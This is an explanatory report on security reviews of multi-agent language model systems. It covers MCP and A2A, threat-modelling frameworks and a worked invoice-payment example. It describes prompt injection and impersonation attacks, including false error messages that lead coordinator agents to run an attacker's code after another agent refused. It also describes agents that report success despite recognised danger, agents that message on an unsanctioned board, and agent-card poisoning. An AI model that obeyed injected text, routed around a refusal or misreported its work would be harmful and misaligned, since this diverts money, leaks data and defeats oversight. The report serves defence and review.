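# Security review of multi-agent language model systems: agent messages, tool permissions and team responsibilities

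## What a security review of a multi-agent system has to answer

A multi-agent system is a set of language model agents that pass work to one another and use software tools to query databases, send e-mail, change files and make payments. A security review establishes what an attacker could make the system do, what would limit the damage, and who has to notice and respond. Most of the method is older than language models. Security engineers have worked on systems whose parts do not trust one another since at least the 1970s, and their vocabulary still applies well. The new difficulty is that the parts communicate in ordinary prose, so a sentence in the wrong place can work like a command.

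### Agents, tools and messages

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government's industry department, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools available, and observes the outcome. A tool is any function or service the agent can call. The model doesn't call tools directly; a surrounding program, the harness, turns its output into an action and turns the result back into text for the next round. The harness matters to reviewers because it is ordinary code that can refuse an action whatever the model has written.

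Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to book a team lunch for twelve people next Thursday. A coordinator agent splits the job. It asks a calendar agent who is free, asks a search agent to find a restaurant that takes groups, and passes the results to a booking agent that can charge the company card. Each agent has its own loop, tools and context, which is the text its model is working from at that moment.

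A message is anything one agent produces that another agent reads, including a note left in a shared file. Reid and colleagues define a link between agents just as broadly, as any channel through which one affects another, from a structured software call to a shared folder. The broad definition matters because a company may have a multi-agent system that nobody there set out to build. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found none that had deliberately connected different agents across business functions through explicit protocols, though coding tools already started worker agents to handle parts of a job. But they noted that assistants working for different employees could interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

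### What MCP and A2A connect

Two open standards now cover much of the communication in these systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. In the lunch case, the booking agent might reach the card payment service over MCP. If the restaurant ran its own reservations agent, the booking agent could communicate with it over A2A.

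Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT. MCP versions are named by release date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project said on release that the main change was to drop sessions, so each request now carries its own protocol version and client details. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, by lead maintainers Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), gives 30 March 2027 as the date of the next version, with releases every six months after that. Features deprecated in the July version will keep working for at least a year, so a reviewer will see old and new behaviour side by side and should record which version each connection uses.

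Google introduced A2A in April 2025. Its first stable specification, version 1.0, followed in March 2026, and the project joined MCP under the same foundation that August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state. A message carries text, files or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. Both messages and artifacts are messages in the wider sense above, since another agent reads them. The client cannot see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets companies cooperate without opening up their systems, but it also means that a security review can map the system only as far as the other party's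 agent.

Both standards have security features. A2A's signed agent cards, for instance, help identify the other agent, but they cannot establish that the text it sends is safe to act on.

### Why text can act as a command

For each agent in the lunch example, the harness joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier steps and any tool results into one long sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts a continuation from the whole sequence. Markers show where the developer's text ends and a web page begins, and developers train models to give their text more weight than the web page. Trained models tend to do this, but nothing in the training enforces it the way file permissions stop a program from writing to a protected file.

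Databases once had a similar weakness, when attackers typed database commands into web forms. Engineers largely fixed it by sending the command and the user's value separately, so that the database never runs the value as a command. A language model has no separate input for data, and it isn't obvious that one would help much, because agents are useful when they act on what they read. If a restaurant's page states that groups over ten must pay a deposit, the search agent should find that and pass it on, but an attacker's version of the same sentence might differ only in the account number given for the deposit.

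Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison named it in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. It is direct when the attacker addresses the model, for example by typing into its chat window. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model was only meant to process, such as a web page, an invoice or an e-mail. Kai Greshake and colleagues described this form in 2023. Indirect injection is the harder problem for agents because the attacker needs no account on the system and the user who triggers the attack has done nothing wrong.

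Filters and better training make these attacks succeed less often, but a careful reviewer assumes that some will still succeed and asks what the misled agent can then reach. Research offers limited help with that question. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 papers on attacks for each one on defences. About 66 per cent of the papers dealt with hostile input, including prompt injection, while only 4.7 per cent dealt with the agent's actions, through tool misuse or escape from the restricted environment meant to contain it. One reviewer classified most of the papers and a second checked fifteen, so the figures are approximate, but classification errors could not plausibly account for so large a gap.

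### Three older ideas

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Security reviewers most often quote least privilege, the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to investigate when somebody misuses a privilege. By this principle, the search agent should have no access to the company card, and the booking agent should be able to do little more than pay restaurants up to a set limit. The principle is harder to apply to agents because they choose their steps as they go, whereas a conventional program needs the same access every day. Developers are therefore tempted to grant an agent any access it might need.

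Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler had authority from both its user and its owner, but no way to specify which one it was using for each file. A confused deputy is a component with legitimate access that is led to use it for someone who lacks that access.

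The booking agent closely fits Hardy's description of a confused deputy. It is allowed to charge the card and the author of a restaurant's web page is not, but a sentence on that page could get the agent to make a charge for the author. The agent is also more exposed than Hardy's compiler, because anything it reads could confuse it, while the compiler could be confused only through a file name in a fixed place.

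The idea of a trust boundary grew out of engineering practice rather than a single founding paper. Engineers draw a system as boxes and arrows and mark the places where parties with different privileges meet. *Threat Modeling* (Adam Shostack, 2014) describes it in roughly those terms. The receiving side needs to check any data that crosses a boundary. In the lunch system, there is an obvious boundary between the search agent and the open web. There is another between the search agent and the booking agent, because the search agent has just read text by strangers and the booking agent can spend money. This second boundary is easier to miss because both agents belong to the same company and run on the same servers.

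It also matters who controls the agent at the other end of a link. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation fully governs links between its own agents and can govern links to a partner's agents through contracts or platform rules, but links to agents on the open web may have no governance at all.

### What several agents add to the risks of one

A single agent with a web browser and a company card is open to indirect prompt injection. Dividing its work among several agents can make the system safer. If the agent that reads the web cannot make payments, an attacker who manipulates it needs another step to spend money. But this benefit depends on somebody enforcing the division, and the connections between the agents create new risks.

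Many organisations put a filter at the edge of the system to scan what users type. The office manager's request would rightly pass. The hostile text enters later, through the search agent's browser. One of the company's own agents then sends the booking agent a summary in new wording, which the edge filter never inspects. Hossain and colleagues note that multi-agent systems open a new channel of attack, especially through message injection and impersonation. In some of the simpler systems that Reid and colleagues came across, a router agent passes the original context to a specialist in full instead of summarising it. This leaves little room for misunderstanding, but it also passes on any attacker's text in full.

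A list of each agent's permissions does not show everything that agent can do, because agents act on each other's requests. An agent can in effect use its own permissions and those of every agent that will act on its requests, directly or through other agents. For example, the search agent has no card, but if the coordinator forwards its findings and the booking agent acts on whatever the coordinator forwards, the search agent can in effect spend money. So can anyone who controls a page that it reads. Reid and colleagues add the case of agents that create further agents. The new agents' authority should generally be a subset of their creator's, and someone has to manage them until they shut down.

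A review also has to establish whether investigators could trace an attack afterwards. The payment log would show a well-formed request from the booking agent, and the search agent's log would show a visit to a restaurant's page. Each record looks normal, and the attack becomes visible only when an investigator puts the two together. According to Reid and colleagues, attribution is a fairly simple matter of record keeping when there is one agent, but investigators may have to reconstruct the chain afterwards when there are several. MCP's July version also retired the session identifier that could be used to group one client's calls to a server, so a team that relied on it for its records now needs an identifier of its own.

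### Four questions and five documents

Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance what could go wrong with a system and writing down what to do about it. Shostack is associated with a version that comes down to four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

These questions are simple, but they are useful because they set an order for the review. Teams tend to start with the third question by buying a filter. A team that has not answered the first question will install the filter at the edge of the system and leave the search agent's summaries unfiltered. More detailed frameworks exist, and they mostly help with the second question by listing kinds of threat.

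A finished review should hand over five things, and the lunch system is small enough to show a line from each.

| Document | What it contains | A line from the lunch system |
|---|---|---|
| System map | Every agent, tool, channel and trust boundary | The search agent reads the open web; its summary reaches the booking agent through the coordinator |
| Ranked threats | What could go wrong, in order of likelihood and harm | A restaurant's page diverts the deposit to an attacker's account |
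| Permission table | What each agent may do with each tool, and within what limits | Booking agent: restaurants only, with a cap per booking. Search agent: no payments |
| Monitoring plan | What the software records, what sets off an alert and who receives it | Alert on any payment to an account that the company has never paid before |
| Named owners | Who answers for each agent, each control and each alert | The head of office services answers for the booking agent and its cap |

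Reviewers answer the first question with the map, the second with the ranked threats, and the third with the other three documents. They answer the last by attacking the finished system and correcting all five documents. The ranking of threats will differ between organisations even where the agents are identical. Reid and colleagues decline to prescribe controls because the same failure can justify very different measures in two deployments, depending on how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

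Reid and colleagues ask for an identifiable party who is accountable for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. This can still leave a gap between agents. If the IT department runs the search agent and finance runs the booking agent, each agent has an owner, but the summary that passes between them may have none. The list of owners needs to include an owner for that channel as well.

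## Mapping the agents, channels, tools and attackers

The review will not cover anything left off the system map. The lunch system is too small to illustrate this well, so the example from here on is an invoice system at an imaginary manufacturing company, where five agents read suppliers' invoices, check them, pay them and report on the spending.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do | Credential |
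|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Requests from finance staff; results from the other agents | Give the other agents work | None outside the system |
| Mail agent | Supplier e-mail and attachments | Extract and summarise invoices | Read access to the invoices mailbox |
| Records agent | Supplier names, bank details, purchase orders | Look up and edit supplier data | Database account with write access |
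| Payments agent | Payment requests; account numbers in the supplier database | Pay from the company's account | Key to the bank's payment service; read access to the database |
| Report agent | Figures from the other agents | Send e-mail to any address | Sending rights on a company mailbox |

The report agent can write to any address because the finance director wants copies to go to the auditors and two outside board members.

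### Whether to use several agents at all

Using fewer agents is often the easiest security control. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to check first whether a fixed workflow would be enough, meaning a program that runs set steps and calls a model only at some of them. Much of the invoice work can be done this way. A program can pay an approved invoice by matching it to a purchase order, comparing the amounts and sending the money to the account on file, and no wording in an e-mail can add a step. A language model is more useful for reading the invoices, which arrive in dozens of layouts.

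Security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) go further in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released jointly in May 2026. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could reduce or drop a repetitive process instead of automating it. A company that took this literally would have no payments agent. The company in the example builds one anyway because its old software repeatedly failed to handle part-deliveries, credit notes and disputed sums. The reviewers should record that reason, because someone will later have to judge whether it justifies the risk.

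Reviewers should ask whether the system needs each agent. If five agents can all message each other, removing one eliminates eight of the twenty one-way channels.

### Listing the parts

The list covers agents, models, tools, credentials, data stores and owners. Credentials take longer to list than agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes twenty agents that share one database password. When one of them runs a suspicious query on salary data, the database log shows only the shared account, so investigators can't tell whether the HR assistant, the analyst or the payroll agent was responsible. The list should therefore show every agent that can use each credential, and any credential that more than one agent can use is a review finding.

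A tool's name may not show what the tool can change. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that label direct changes to a production database "Update customer record". In the invoice system, an "update supplier" tool might correct a telephone number or replace a bank account, so the reviewers should list those as two operations. They should also record who publishes each tool and which version the company approved.

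For each model, the list needs the provider, the version and the agents that run on it. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same base model tend to share blind spots. If the company later adds an agent to check the payments agent's work, it would be a weak check if it ran on the same model.

The data stores here are the supplier database, the folder where the mail agent saves attachments, and any memory an agent keeps from one task to the next. Every line needs an owner's name and a note of when the software checks the permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and then rely on the stored result. An attacker can keep using a stored approval long after the reason for it has gone.

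### Drawing the channels

If every agent can send messages to every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1) directed channels, because each sender has *n* − 1 possible receivers. Five agents therefore have 5 × 4 = 20 channels. If all messages go through the coordinator, which is one of the five, there are four channels to it and four from it, or 2(*n* − 1) = 8. Ten agents would have 90 channels in the first layout and 18 in the second.

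Eight channels are much easier to inspect than twenty, but a stranger's text can still reach the agent that spends money in two hops, using only approved channels. For example, the mail agent receives a stranger's e-mail and passes a summary to the coordinator, which then passes a payment request to the payments agent.

| Layout | Directed channels | Shortest route, mail agent to payments agent | All routes that visit no agent twice |
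|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent can message every other | 20 | 1 hop | 16 |
| All messages go through the coordinator | 8 | 2 hops | 1 |
| As above, but the payments agent also reads account numbers that the records agent has written | 9 | 2 hops | 2 |

Text can reach the payments agent by 16 routes. It can go there directly (1 route) or pass through one of the other three agents (3), two of them in either order (6), or all three in any order (6).

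The last row of the table describes the invoice system as the company built it. In the ninth channel, the records agent saves a bank account number in the supplier database, and the payments agent looks it up later. This channel is easy to overlook because neither agent sends the other anything, but it counts as one under the broad definition of a message, and it bypasses the coordinator.

To find such channels, the reviewers list the agents that can write to each data store and the agents that can read from it, then draw a channel from each writer to each reader. They should do the same for shared folders, long-term memory, ticket comments, message queues and the package services from which agents download software. Reviewers will still miss some channels. For example, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it found that supposedly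 isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

### Tracing text to harm

The reviewers now mark two kinds of place on the map. The first is anywhere text that the company does not control enters the system. In the invoice system, that means supplier e-mails and their attachments, the output and descriptions of other companies' tools, and the free-text fields of the supplier database, since some of their contents came from earlier e-mails. Staff requests also count if people outside the finance team can make them. The second is anywhere an agent can do harm. The payments agent can send money, the records agent can change bank details, and the report agent can send confidential data out of the company.

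Then they trace every path from an entry point to a possible harm. For a supplier's e-mail there are at least three:

1. The text goes through the coordinator to the payments agent, which pays a false invoice.
2. The text goes through the coordinator to the records agent, which replaces a real supplier's bank details. Nothing else happens until that supplier's next genuine invoice, when the payments agent sends the right amount to the wrong account.
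3. The text goes through the coordinator to the report agent, which sends something confidential to an outside address.

The change of bank details is probably the most dangerous path. Weeks may pass between the e-mail and the loss, and the payments agent works as it should. A team that traces one task at a time will miss this path because it starts in one task and ends in another.

Reviewers need a further trace for the leak through the report agent, because that agent holds no supplier data. The data has to travel from the records agent through the coordinator, while the attacker's text travels from the mail agent. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same pattern with two agents. One can read customer data but cannot send e-mail, and the other can send e-mail but cannot read the database. Each agent has sensible limits, but together they can send the customer data to an attacker. Reviewers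 therefore need to trace where hostile text can go and, separately, where confidential data can go.

A path on the map shows only that text could travel along it. Reviewers need experiments to measure how often an injected instruction survives each rewording along the way, and the next section discusses this. At this stage, they should keep every path, including those that look unlikely.

### Writing down what each attacker controls

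A path matters only if somebody can use it, so the reviewers need to state what they assume each attacker controls. Five attackers seem enough for the invoice system:

- **A stranger with an e-mail account** controls the wording and attachments of a message and the name it displays, but not a supplier's real address.
- **A thief who has taken over a supplier's mailbox** can write from the right address, in an existing conversation, about an invoice that the company really owes.
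- **An employee outside the finance team** can send the coordinator requests but has no right to pay anyone or to change supplier data.
- **The publisher of a tool**, or somebody who has broken into the publisher's systems, controls the tool's description and everything it returns.
- **Somebody who has stolen an agent's credential** can use whatever the credential opens without going through the model at all.

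Which controls are worth having depends on these assumptions. Checking the sender's address may stop the stranger, but it won't stop messages from the stolen mailbox, because they come from the correct address. Training the model better may help against both, but not against the stolen credential.

An employee is easy to underrate as an attacker because the request comes from inside the company. In an example from the Five Eyes agencies, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update on every device and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not allowed to delete them.

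### Three tiers of governance

The map must also show who governs the agent at each end of a channel. Reid and colleagues use the distinction between internal, partner and open-web links to define three tiers of deployment. The tier depends on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can change or stop any of them. The invoice system fits this category as long as its five agents interact only with each other and with people. Buying the model from a vendor doesn't change that, because Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

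Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common set of rules. For example, the company and its suppliers might join an online marketplace where each runs its own agents. The marketplace operator would set the terms and keep shared records. The company could still shut down its own payments agent, but it would have to rely on the operator to deal with a supplier's agent that misbehaved.

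An open environment has no central authority. Agents meet through public infrastructure, and neither side should trust the other by default, so each has to contain and verify every interaction. The invoice system would be in this tier if its mail agent negotiated with any agent that wrote to it. Each tier keeps the risks of the one before it and adds new ones, while more of the controls depend on other organisations.

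Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier through its own decisions about deployment, but a case they warn about doesn't fit this well. A company may design a system to deal with human suppliers or customers and class it as singular. If a supplier then starts using an agent, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't control and can fail in the ways typical of the harder tiers. The company didn't decide to make this change and may not have noticed it.

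A supplier's accounts department could connect an agent to its mailbox on any working day, and from then on the invoice system's mail agent would be reading another agent's messages. The company can't reliably tell from the text whether a person or an agent wrote an e-mail. It would therefore be prudent to mark the sender of every supplier e-mail as "person or agent, unknown" and to check the paths from the mailbox as if the system were already in an open environment.

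### What the standard methods find and miss

After drawing the paths, someone still has to work out what could go wrong on each. Four of the published threat lists are worth applying to the invoice system, but none is complete.

Microsoft's STRIDE model has six categories of threat, and all apply here. A thief could pose as a supplier (spoofing) or alter a bank account number (tampering). The company might be unable to prove which agent ordered a payment (repudiation). The report agent could leak supplier data (information disclosure), and thousands of false invoices could clog the system (denial of service). A stranger could also gain the ability to spend the company's money (elevation of privilege).

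Huang (2025) objects in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* that STRIDE does not explicitly consider how several agents interact. Huang was introducing a rival method, but the two-hop path supports the objection. The mail agent is genuine, nobody tampers with its message on the way, and the payments agent uses only permissions it has. A team that applies STRIDE's six categories to each agent and channel separately could therefore find nothing wrong, and would have to apply them to the whole path to see the problem.

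Huang's own method, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks, the software for building agents
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance, which cuts across the others
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents deal with users, applications and each other

The team lists the threats in each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, ranks them all by likelihood and impact, and plans and monitors its controls. On the invoice system, this would identify threats that STRIDE doesn't specifically prompt a team to consider, such as a compromised software library in the third layer or false data in the monitoring system in the fifth. In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker uses a weakness in the infrastructure to corrupt the agent's data and, at the next update, the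 model.

But the path from the mail agent to the payments agent stays within the seventh layer, where all five agents sit, so the search for cross-layer threats misses the route that matters most. Huang does discuss attacks on communication between agents, such as an attacker injecting data into the channel, and recommends secure protocols, mutual authentication and input validation. The first two would not help here, because the hostile text arrives in an authentic message from a legitimate agent. The list for the seventh layer includes manipulated goals and misused tools, so a careful team would still record the harm, but it might not record the route the attack took.

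OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software, also has a general list of agent threats. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies that list to systems of several agents. The guide covers threats including tool misuse, memory poisoning and the exploitation of trust by compromised or impersonated agents. In the invoice system, these three threats apply to the payments agent, the supplier database and the coordinator respectively.

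Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, propose 17 more classes of threat. They judge that the guide omits ten of these and partly covers the other seven. Several would matter to the company if it added an agent to check payments. The checking agent might inherit permission to make payments itself, or the coordinator might override its objections. An uncompromised payments agent might still report a doubtful payment as a success. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also include harm done by security filters, such as when a filter cleans up a supplier's message and removes the line saying that half the goods are still to come, so the company pays the full amount.

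They support their proposal by comparing categories, with an example for each, but they did not test whether reviewers who used the longer list found more problems. Some of the additions, such as agents that learn to score well on a flawed measure, can occur without an attacker, so a security team may want to hand those to whoever is responsible for quality.

The Five Eyes agencies group the risks under five headings: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability (covered in a later section). Their example of a privilege risk is a procurement agent that resembles the invoice system. The organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its access, changes contracts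 and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent.

Of the four methods, this one shows a finance department most clearly what could happen to it, but it is less useful for finding attack paths. The procurement agent had far more access than it needed, so the natural fix is to remove some. But even if each of the five invoice agents had only the access its work requires, a stranger's e-mail would still be two hops from the bank account.

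Whichever method a team chooses, some threats won't fit a single category. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, includes a tool that changes its behaviour after approval. This threat falls under several categories in OWASP's list for agents but matches none of them precisely. For a review, this is a small problem. The team should describe the threat by its path, from the entry point through the agents it reaches to the harm it causes, and use the category only for sorting.

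### A comparison of sixteen frameworks

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the problem the published frameworks cover. They used generative AI to draft about 1,700 possible threats from an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, and a specialist in agent systems reviewed them. The final comparison uses 193 items in nine categories. For each item, a framework scored 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage and 3 for direct and specific measures. A framework's coverage is the share of items on which it scored at least 2.

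The Top 10 for Agentic Applications had the highest coverage, at 65.3 per cent. OWASP (2025) published it in December as a separate document from the multi-agent guide. A toolkit from the US Department of Defense and a framework called ATFAA-SHIELD followed at 62.2 per cent each, and the lowest of the sixteen reached 6.2 per cent.

The leading coverage figure, 65.3 per cent, makes the frameworks look more thorough than they are. It represents 126 items, but OWASP's list scored 3 on only 28 of them. For the other 98, a reader would find something relevant but have to work out the rest.

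Nguyen and colleagues state in their abstract that no framework covers a majority of any single category, but their own scores contradict this. OWASP's list averaged 2.16 on identity and provenance, which would require at least 58 per cent of the items in that category to be covered, even if every covered item scored the maximum of 3. The scores do support the weaker claim that every category averaged below 1.6 across all sixteen frameworks. The lowest averages were 1.23 for non-determinism, meaning that the same input can lead to different actions, and 1.34 for data leakage.

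The list of threats also needs caution. Nguyen and colleagues say the items are plausible attacks derived from descriptions of systems, which attackers have not necessarily used. All items count equally, so injection, the main worry for the invoice system, accounts for only 7 of the 193, while non-determinism accounts for 34. No framework covered five of the items, but three of those concern specialised planning algorithms, and one is a catch-all for "other" trust risks, which no framework could have addressed specifically. The study is a fair guide to which document to open first, but its percentages depend too much on the choice of items to show how safe a company would be after following one.

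### Guidance still in preparation

Organisations that work with the US government often have to use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system by selecting controls and explaining how they apply. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* project will do this for AI. It was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with an executive order.

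The project page lists five use cases, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. As of the October update, NIST had published a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI (January 2026), but no overlay for multi-agent systems. A supplier that claims to comply with a NIST multi-agent overlay is therefore either mistaken or describing its own selection of controls, and the reviewers should ask to see that selection.

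OWASP's website lists *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, the second version of its guide to building agent software, among the resources for November 2026. A review that cites the guide should therefore state which version it used.

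## How attacks and errors travel between agents

The map of the invoice system shows where a stranger's text could go, but not whether it would still have any effect after two or three agents had reworded it. An instruction or a mistake can pass between agents in six main ways. Attackers can use five of these, and the sixth is ordinary error. Most of the published success rates come from models that vendors have since replaced, so they are better for comparing attacks than for predicting how often they would work today.

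### Relayed instructions

An attacker can exploit messages between agents when one agent reads text from outside the system and another, with more powerful tools, acts on its reports. The first agent can pass on the attack just by reporting what it read, without doing anything harmful itself, because the second agent may treat the report as part of its job.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports tests of attacks on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In the simplest attack, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file that contains a false error message. According to the message, the reader lacks permission and has to run the file as a program to open it. The agent that reads files reports the error to the coordinator, as it would report a real one. To get round the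 problem, the coordinator tells another agent to run the file, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

Triedman and colleagues explain the attack by separating data (the content the user asked for) from metadata (the status reports, error messages and progress notes that help the coordinator choose the next step). A coordinator has to respond to error reports to be useful, so an attacker who can write a convincing one can influence which agent works next and on what.

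The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ten attempts for each combination of settings. When the false error was on a web page, the attack succeeded in 45 to 64 per cent of attempts, averaged across models, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. These averages may be too low. For the three AutoGen set-ups, the published averages are 58, 64 and 58 per cent, but the rates given for individual models average 67, 70 and 77 per cent. The published averages match the results for local files instead, so two columns were probably swapped.

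When the user asked directly for a program of this kind, GPT-4o never ran it and refused outright 72 per cent of the time. But in the web test, systems built on the same model ran the attacker's program in at least 58 per cent of attempts, whichever framework they used.

A refusal by one agent did not reliably stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself. It added a note that nobody should run the code, but a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put a warning in the code, but it reported success to the coordinator, which then told the coding agent to run the code. A reviewer should check what the coordinator does after a refusal, because the refusal achieves little if the coordinator then looks for another agent to do the same job.

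In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci and colleagues (2025) had one agent send another a harmful command without a false error or any other pretext. Every model they tested ran the command and still completed the assigned task correctly, so a user would have had no reason to suspect anything. This result is the share of models that ran the command and does not show how often each one would. The attack also requires the receiving agent to have access to a terminal.

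Some of the best evidence on newer models concerns only the first step, in which an agent obeys text it was meant to process. The AI Now Institute, a research group, planted instructions in a software library's documentation and had coding agents check the library for security problems. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*, the same text could get each of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to run a malicious program. The agents were in a mode that lets them approve their own commands. Each worked alone, so the test does not show whether a second agent would have obeyed the first.

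A low success rate would not make the invoice system safe, because a stranger can send as many e-mails as he likes. If each e-mail independently had a 1 per cent chance of working, 300 e-mails would give him about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

The closest equivalent to the false error would be a notice on an invoice claiming that the invoice will fail validation until somebody updates the supplier's bank details. The mail agent accurately reports the notice to the coordinator, which asks the records agent to make the change. The records agent has permission to do so. Each agent has done its job, but the payment for the supplier's next genuine invoice will go to the attacker.

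### The same weakness in a commercial product

Now Assist is a set of AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for internal requests and records. AppOmni, which sells security for business software, found that these agents could discover and recruit each other. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes how an agent with few permissions could read text planted by an attacker and get a more powerful agent to act on it. The attacker could then copy confidential data or change records, even with ServiceNow's protection features switched on.

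AppOmni traced the risk to configuration, including the choice of model and a default that groups agents into teams. Its researcher Aaron Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour followed from the default options and wasn't a bug in the AI. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for these agents, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The AI Agent Index, a public database of agent products, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident. It is still useful to a reviewer because anyone can inspect the settings involved. If the manufacturing company built its invoice system on a platform with such defaults, all five agents might be able to recruit each other, which would create twenty channels regardless of what the design document showed.

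### What the October 2026 cases established

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, had found a way to make agents at large organisations pass malicious instructions to one another. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026), for example, described the problem as one agent trusting another too easily. The fixes that followed support a narrower claim.

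Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed the same type of fault in their MCP servers. The fault is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address that the attacker could not reach directly. An agent gives the server a web address, and the server sends a request there without checking where the address leads. Google's tool for connecting agents to databases had this fault, with a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content. One checked addresses against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it received.

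Google's advisory confirms its flaw and credits Mohiuddin, but several other details come from his account. He also reported that five servers run by the US federal government still had open findings.

In May, the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) had described a longer attack chain, in which an attacker enters through one protocol, such as MCP, and uses the trust between protocols to reach something available only through another, such as A2A. Each of the five repairs fixed a server that accepted an address from an agent with too little checking. That would have been a fault even without a second agent, so the repairs do not demonstrate the whole chain.

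Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that the attacks are essentially a form of prompt injection, the Russian technology site iXBT reports. He is right about how the hostile text gets in, but the name affects which fix a team chooses. A team that treats the problem as prompt injection may buy a filter for the model's input, whereas Google added code that blocks forbidden network addresses no matter how the attacker misled the agent. In the invoice system, the reviewers would look for any tool that downloads invoices from links, because a link in a supplier's e-mail could lead to the company's internal payroll server.

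### Impersonation

Software can usually identify which agent sent a message, but the model reading the message receives only text, some of which may be falsely attributed to another sender. Impersonation works when the receiving agent relies on that attribution and no code checks it against the actual sender.

The false errors in Triedman and colleagues' experiments are a form of impersonation, because the attacker disguises text as output from the computer. They wrote three versions: a programming error, a website's refusal of access and a general "access denied" notice. For comparison, they tried three older kinds of indirect injection, which succeeded in no more than 1 per cent of attempts on any set-up they tested. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the disguise, because the attacks also differed in the actions requested. But it suggests that a filter trained to spot the older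 wording could miss an ordinary-looking error message.

In A2A, an attacker can also put the false claim in an agent card, which the agent that hands out work reads to decide which agent gets each task. LevelBlue, a security company, describes how an attacker who controls one agent could abuse its card to win all the tasks and see the data that comes with them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a related attack, in which the model follows an instruction in the card while planning and sends the user's data to an address the attacker chose. Poisoned tool descriptions work in much the same way. Both accounts describe possible attacks but give little idea of how often they would succeed.

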